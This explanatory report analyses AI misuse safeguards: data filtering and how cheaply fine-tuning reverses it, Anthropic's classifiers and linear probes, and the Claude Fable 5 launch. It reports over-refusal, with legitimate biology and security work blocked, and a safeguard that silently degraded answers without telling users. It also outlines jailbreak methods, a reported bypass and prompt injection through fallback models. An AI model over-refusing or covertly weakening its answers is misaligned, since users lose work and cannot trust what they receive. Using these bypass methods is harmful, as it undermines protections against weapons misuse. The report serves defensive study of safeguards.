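Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filtering by training both filtered models and an unfiltered one to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Document filtering can apparently make over-refusal worse, even though it doesn't itself train the model to refuse.

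Rathi and Radford think a model trained with token removal learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. That works for refusing a whole subject but not for distinguishing between topics within it. Their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

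Token removal was also the most durable method in these tests. Restoring the largest model's normal performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning with RMU. It took 3 times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. That last figure is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects and models and compared filtering with different safeguards, so its advantage over other methods probably varies a good deal.

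Filtering depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, and a large enough model can learn much of what it needs from the rest. But stricter filters lowered performance on everything, the same trade-off OpenAI faced with its images.

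### Letting the network do the sorting

Selective gradient masking is meant to make labelling errors less harmful. The entanglement experiment on Wikipedia used it to separate biology from other subjects, but Shilov and colleagues designed it to remove a subject altogether. After training, the developer sets the weights reserved for that subject to zero.

The method doesn't need a label for every dangerous passage. Once the reserved part starts to specialise, it also does most of the learning from similar text that the classifier missed. Shilov and colleagues showed this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled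 amount. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

They then removed biology from models with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, and compared masking with two document filters. The weak filter discarded only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment, since these contain some biology. All the models used the same amount of computing.

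Both filters slightly improved the models' general knowledge, because computing that would have gone into biology went into other subjects. But even the weak filter, which kept every article on medicine and chemistry, made the model somewhat worse at those subjects than a model trained on everything. Better labelling can't prevent this loss, because the model would have learned some medicine from the biology articles that were removed.

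Masking removed more of the model's biology knowledge than either filter. It did less damage in neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but more than the weak one. It also slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as training an ordinary model with 5% less compute would. For a leading company, 5% of a training run costs a lot of money, though far less than training a second model.

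Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it knew as much biology as a model trained on everything:

| How the developer removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover it | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

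The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. An attacker therefore needed roughly two-thirds of that amount, which suggests that little biology knowledge remained in the model. RMU's much lower figure suggests that most of the knowledge was still there after unlearning. But the models were tiny, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

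The reserved part also lets a developer get two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects by giving an 800-million-weight model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and it required only one training run, while filtering would have needed five.

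When half of the training data had no labels, switching off a module left the model knowing as much about that subject as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Separate modules therefore worked better than filtering when labels were missing, but the model still knew a lot about the subject. Roland and colleagues also warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

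### Eighty dollars to undo a filter

Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone might also use them to design a more dangerous virus. The models' weights are usually published, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards developers can build in. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to test how well filtering works (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

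The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The broadest removed every viral protein and its close relatives, or 4.8% of the data. For models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, and the narrowest raised it by 0.102. The loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. On a separate test of how parts of a protein fold together, the largest filtered model did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered one.

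Removing viral proteins from the training data does little harm to legitimate users who don't work on viruses. This is probably because protein models learn little about other proteins from viral ones, whereas a text model learns something about medicine from biology articles. A vaccine researcher would still lose a useful tool. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins reduced the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

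The protection was uneven, however. In the largest model, most of the lost ability involved retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions about mutations in influenza's family hardly changed, despite a respectable average effect across all viruses. On that test, filtering would have given a developer worried about a flu pandemic almost no protection. The base models were also already weak on viruses, and the researchers trained each version only once.

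Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins removed from their training data, which restored almost all the lost ability. Larger models took more computing to restore, but even the largest needed only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. In the models with 650 million weights, fine-tuning also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, a larger change than filtering had caused. That damage would matter little to someone who wanted the model only for work on viruses.

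The same researchers estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than 100 dollars. The 10,000 steps that made the filter look durable are a long attack by the standards of earlier research, but they cost little for anyone who already has the right equipment, skills and text.

Getting the text may be an attacker's main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP documents and questions are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information, yet cost over 200,000 dollars to produce. An attacker who wanted genuinely dangerous material might need expert help to assemble it. By contrast, most viral protein sequences are already in public databases, so filtering them out of a protein model's training data gives little lasting protection unless someone also restricts access to the sequences or the model.

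## Can a separate filter around the model avoid the trade-off?

A safety classifier runs alongside the model, so it avoids the damage that comes from changing the model's weights. Blocking questions about dangerous viruses, for example, doesn't make the model worse at medicine. But the classifier still has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and each time it blocks a harmless one, a user loses an answer the model could have given. How much users lose depends on how accurate the classifier is and how rare real misuse is. Anthropic has published detailed figures on its own classifiers, first in research papers and later during the difficult release of Claude Fable 5.

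### Rules, examples and a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building a classifier, which starts with written rules called a "constitution". For chemical weapons, the constitution lists harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as common medications and school chemistry. The harmless list is essential for limiting false positives, much as refusal training needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

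A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers on every subject in both lists. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, while another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole set. To cover a new kind of misuse, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

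The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the product cuts the answer off.

The developer chooses the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. These limits included a rise in refusals of at most 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-message conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

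### A strong filter that refused 44% of requests

Anthropic's prototype filter was hard to break, but it refused too many requests to be usable as a product. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

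For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. With rules about chemical weapons only, this version blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that weren't in its training data, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

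The false positive rate rose to about 1.74% when the same method used rules covering all four kinds of weapons, and chemistry questions were wrongly flagged more often than average. No human red team had targeted the improved version, so the thousands of hours of failed attacks are evidence only about the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

### Making the filter cheaper

Further testing, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found ways around these classifiers. Some attackers scattered the parts of a harmful request through harmless text, and others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent on its own. These disguises also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. A filter can therefore hinder attackers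 even when they get past it.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the older pair. To reduce the computing required, Cunningham and colleagues screen exchanges with a lighter check first and run the exchange classifier only on suspicious ones.

In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a short formula applied to activations that the protected model has already computed:

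$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The score $z_t$ can be any number, and the formula on the right turns it into $p_t$, a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

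A probe that reacted to single tokens would often block harmless text, so training uses the average score over 16 tokens. Suppose one alarming token in a history essay scores 8 and the 15 tokens around it each score −4. Alone, the alarming token would get a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average score is (8 − 60) ÷ 16 = −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%, so the essay continues.

Training must also handle answers that start harmlessly and become dangerous later. Two answers might share an opening paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

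When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the larger classifier work better together than either does alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

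| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. The newest system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, assuming the older pair added roughly a quarter, as Sharma and colleagues' classifiers did.

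The drop in the refusal rate is smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the Cunningham group's own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The newest system also refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

The newest system's lead in robustness could be luck. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the older pair's rate and about two at the rate of the two classifiers in sequence, and one isn't far from either number. Still, they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

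### The arithmetic of rare harm

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

The general formula is

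$$\text{share of flags that are harmful} = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

where $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the false positive rate. With 100 harmful requests in a million and a catch rate of 99%, the results are:

| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
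|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

For half its flags to be correct, the classifier can wrongly flag only one harmless request in 10,000. But this limit also depends on who is using the product. If 1,000 requests in a million were harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000 and still meet that target. A developer can't calculate the share of correct flags without knowing how common misuse is, and undetected misuse is hard to count.

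This is why it helps to put a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues' probe passed about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. In the example above, that would be 55,000 requests. If they included all 100 harmful ones, harmful requests would be 18 times as common in the larger classifier's input as in the full traffic.

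The developer can also let the filter miss more harmful requests. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the catch rate from 99% to 90% and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, nine more harmful requests get through and about 9,000 fewer harmless ones are blocked. That is a good trade-off if the harmful requests are for rude poems, but perhaps not if they are for help with a biological weapon.

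### A wide safety margin

Anthropic made that choice on a large scale with Claude Fable 5. It launched the model on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, and work on building frontier AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Anthropic later wrote that it had also moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

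The safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, helps catch disguised dangerous requests. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and the developer wants to stop everything above 70. If a jailbreak lowers scores by 20 points, a request with a true score of 85 would score 65 and get past a threshold of 70. A threshold of 50 would block it, but would also block every undisguised request that scores between 50 and 70.

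In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That looks far worse than the 0.05% of real traffic refused by the classifier in the January paper, but a session can contain many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags each harmless request with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ requests is

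$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of being interrupted at least once. The two systems also cover different subjects. The earlier classifiers looked for a narrow set of questions about weapons, while Fable 5 at first sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

The effect on a user also depended on how they reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged requests to Fable 5. Developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

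According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the independent testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. It sent refused questions to Opus 4.8 for one set and counted each refusal as a wrong answer for the other.

| Test | Refused questions sent to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a mix of economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
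| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5's general score hardly changed, but its science score fell by 38 points, which moved the model from second place to 94th. The science score fell because the classifier stopped Fable 5 from answering, not because the model had become worse at science. Vals AI found that nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity were refused. Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 4.8 took over about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first in that index, but only 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8.

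These exam results are better evidence than Anthropic's own average because outsiders collected them. But exams contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations do, so the results show how much a scientist could lose and don't measure the loss for most users.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The safeguard on building frontier AI worked differently at first. If someone asked for help with a task such as building the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would answer at reduced capability, with no notice to the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

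Despite the small number, critics objected strongly that users couldn't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best effort, so a false positive would look like an ordinary bad answer that the user might rely on. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, it had changed the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model.

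The change was quick, but Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, though it published no measured increase. One plausible reason is that people learn from visible blocks which wordings fail, so the classifier needs a wider margin to catch their next attempts.

### A reported bypass and its repair

In the Amazon researchers' bypass, Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US then imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

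Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among the weaker models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, the bypass had reached only the safety margin, and the classifiers had been blocking help that people could get elsewhere.

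The company trained its new classifier anyway, accepting more false positives in routine coding to block the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so the fix probably prevented very little harm and may have served mainly to satisfy the government.

An attacker can try many times, so "over 99%" doesn't mean that the filter would stop 99% of attackers. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker may lose their account long before the hundredth. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

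The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations, over 100 according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. During the standoff, people who use these models to defend computer systems lost much more than they would have from any false positive.

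After this episode, Anthropic proposed that the industry grade jailbreaks by severity. The grade would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability. A government using such a scale might have waited for the repair instead of restricting the models.

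### Narrowing the margin

The largest reduction in blocked requests came on 7 August, with an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could then get Fable 5's help understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and learning biology.

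The update shows that much of the original over-blocking was temporary. Anthropic had launched with almost all biology blocked because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. But after the update, it still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

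The 85% figure also doesn't measure how much the classifier improved, because a developer can reduce fallbacks either by telling harmless and dangerous requests apart more accurately or by blocking less. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at subtle distinctions and says it checked that harmful and dual-use research questions would "generally" still trigger it. But it gave no figure for how many such questions got through before and after, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came without loss of safety.

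Changes to cybersecurity safeguards came next, when Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic therefore had a commercial as well as a technical reason to reduce them.

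Some of this reduction came from a change in policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. In June, a bypass that made Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities had been enough to bring export controls, and less than three months later Anthropic allowed the public to do much of the same work.

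Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers therefore still blocked more coding work that was purely defensive than those of Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's lighter filter missed some of the searches in compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to stop.

### Side effects of the fallback

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so comparing their scores gives an unusually direct measure of how much the filter reduces performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, highlights their results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proof and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber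 safeguards intervened", although paddo says none of the tasks involves cybersecurity.

The post treats the 5.1-point gap as clearly real. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap could partly be chance if the two results were independent. But Anthropic knows which tasks its safeguards interrupted, and its explanation is more convincing than the statistics alone. The post's wording also suggests that the released product, with its newer safeguards, may lose fewer points.

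Sending a blocked request to an older model can also create a weakness. The post cites Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In one test, the filter sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The tests used suspicious material, so ordinary users would see far fewer fallbacks. But when a fallback does happen, the filter can give a user's legitimate work to a model that is easier to trick.

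The fallback models can also comply with harmful requests. In a passage that paddo quotes from the system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks seems slightly less well behaved than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallbacks, which are older models, answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Refusing flagged requests outright would avoid this, but wrongly flagged users would then get no answer.

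### What gets past the filter

Nearly all the figures on Fable's safeguards come from Anthropic, and most concern harmless requests. Neither the launch announcement nor the August update gave a false negative rate for real use, meaning the share of harmful requests that the classifiers miss. In June, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests as single messages, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model had complied with none of the requests. Outside attackers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

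The September system card comes closest to a general figure. It measures recall, the share of harmful examples that a classifier flags, and reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they caught essentially all the harmful examples. This is a good result, but on examples that Anthropic chose. It doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifiers miss in real traffic, where attackers adapt and nobody has labelled requests in advance.

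Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that some misuse did escape its usual checks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method that has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. Following a short added instruction, Claude judges whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June, they write, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. They don't say that this misuse involved the weapons or hacking that Fable's blocking classifiers target.

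On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out misuse that both missed. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking requests if misuse were as rare as 100 in a million. It is easier to tolerate when flags only determine which conversations to review, because a mistake then takes up a reviewer's time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, but the user still gets an answer.

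Checking conversations afterwards requires storing them. Anthropic began storing all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the test's secret questions on its servers.

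## If the same answer can help or harm, where should misuse be stopped?

Better classifiers make fewer mistakes about what a request means, but they can't help when two people send the same request for different purposes. This is common with dual-use knowledge, which can be used to help or harm. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example from computer security, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person asking may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, and the correct list of flaws is the same either way.

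### What a classifier cannot know

A classifier gives the same score whenever it receives the same input. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner send identical words, the classifier must block both or neither, however large or well trained it is. The developer is therefore making one decision for everyone who sends that request.

Suppose a share $q$ of those people intend harm. Let $B$ be the average benefit of answering an honest user and $H$ the average harm that the answer adds when a malicious user gets it. Answering does more good than harm when

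$$(1-q)\,B > q\,H \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 999 times the benefit, the developer should answer only when fewer than one sender in 1,000 is malicious. If the true share is one in 200, refusing is the right decision, even though 199 honest people lose their answer for each malicious person refused. A better classifier can't reduce that loss. Nobody knows the malicious share $q$ or the harm $H$ precisely for a real request, so developers have to guess.

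A classifier can also read the rest of the conversation, which sometimes reveals the user's purpose. But the user decides what goes into the conversation, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated malicious users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. To distinguish them from real researchers, a developer needs information that malicious users can't make up.

### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

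*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for looking beyond the model. They start from the premise that whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. For example, a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment, can be an ordinary message about a work deadline that is malicious because of the web page behind the link.

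Narayanan and Kapoor add that the model doesn't have this context, and that an attacker can withhold it by asking only for the email and adding the link later. To be certain that a model writes no phishing emails, a developer must therefore stop it from writing any emails, including marketing emails. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work equally well on emails that people write themselves.

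The argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, because the attacker never asks for anything the model's policy forbids. An attacker spreading disinformation could have a truthful model summarise real news stories and then add the misleading context separately. The argument also applies to the classifiers that developers place around a model, since they have no more information than the model does about the link between the answer and the harm.

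This argument is convincing for phishing, but its last step is weak. Even if a model can't tell good purposes from bad, whether it should answer also depends on how much harm answering would do and how much honest users would lose if it refused. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to conceding this in a correction to their own essay. They accept that some content is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and that models should refuse to produce it. They had originally put nonconsensual intimate images in the same category, until a reader pointed out that the model doesn't know whether the person consented. The model therefore can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as with phishing, yet they still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is a worthwhile trade-off. Honest users lose much less from that refusal than they would if models refused to write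 emails.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This modest conclusion fits the cases better than the essay's title does.

A safeguard that only makes misuse harder can also be worth having. How much harder depends on what the attacker could do without the model. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on making pathogens was readily available online, and that the difficult parts were obtaining materials, growing cells safely and spreading the result. But by August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. This is the company's assessment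 of its own product, though acting on it meant turning away biologists who wanted to use the model. If the assessment is right, $H$ has risen a great deal since 2024.

The essay's account of the side effects has proved more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have to refuse to help with any sort of bioengineering to be sure of not helping bioterrorists. They meant this to illustrate how little safeguards in a model can do, but Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to refusing that broadly when it launched.

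### When the other defences are missing

Advice to rely on defences outside the model is not much use where those defences have gaps. Defences against biological misuse are in a worse state than email scanners, which have had a couple of decades to improve. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder argues that the cases expose gaps in federal rules on risky research and in DNA screening, which checks orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and that Anthropic blocked the users without any law requiring it to.

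Infrastructure may have a similar problem. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. It covers the operators' own use of AI, not misuse by outsiders, but an operator that can't manage its own systems is poorly placed to withstand an attack on them.

Defences outside the model also shift the burden onto other people, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Once any photograph could be AI-generated, for example, everyone has to change how they judge what they see online. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of this burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal way to make them.

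Two and a half years later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, took a position that is easier to defend. They favour a broad portfolio of defences, including model alignment. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm that gets past the other defences, the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think a plan that relies on keeping such models away from attackers will eventually fail. The essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its agenda, so it offers little evidence about which resilience measures work. But the forecast is plausible, and the argument no longer depends on safeguards in models being futile.

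### Asking who is asking

Developers have started to collect the missing information about who is making a request. Checking identities divides the people who send the same request into groups with different values of $q$. Suppose one in 200 members of the public who ask for a working exploit means harm, but only one in 20,000 verified security professionals does. With the threshold at one in 1,000, the developer should refuse the public and answer the professionals.

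Anthropic did this by hand in 2025 for a few users, exempting them from its classifiers after examining their organisations and security practices. In October 2026 it expanded its scheme for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that defenders need another form of access because the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), describes three levels of access. In this program, red teams attack an organisation's computer systems, not a model's safeguards.

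| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
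| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Every organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least once a week. Red teams must also pass background checks and work on devices their employer controls. These conditions make sense because anyone who stole an approved account would also get its permissions. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Some activities remain off limits to everybody, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything the user describes as malicious.

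Honest applicants can still be rejected. An earlier version of the page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists possible reasons, such as a main business outside defence, or a country whose laws might force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign electricity company's access to the strongest testing tools depends partly on that government.

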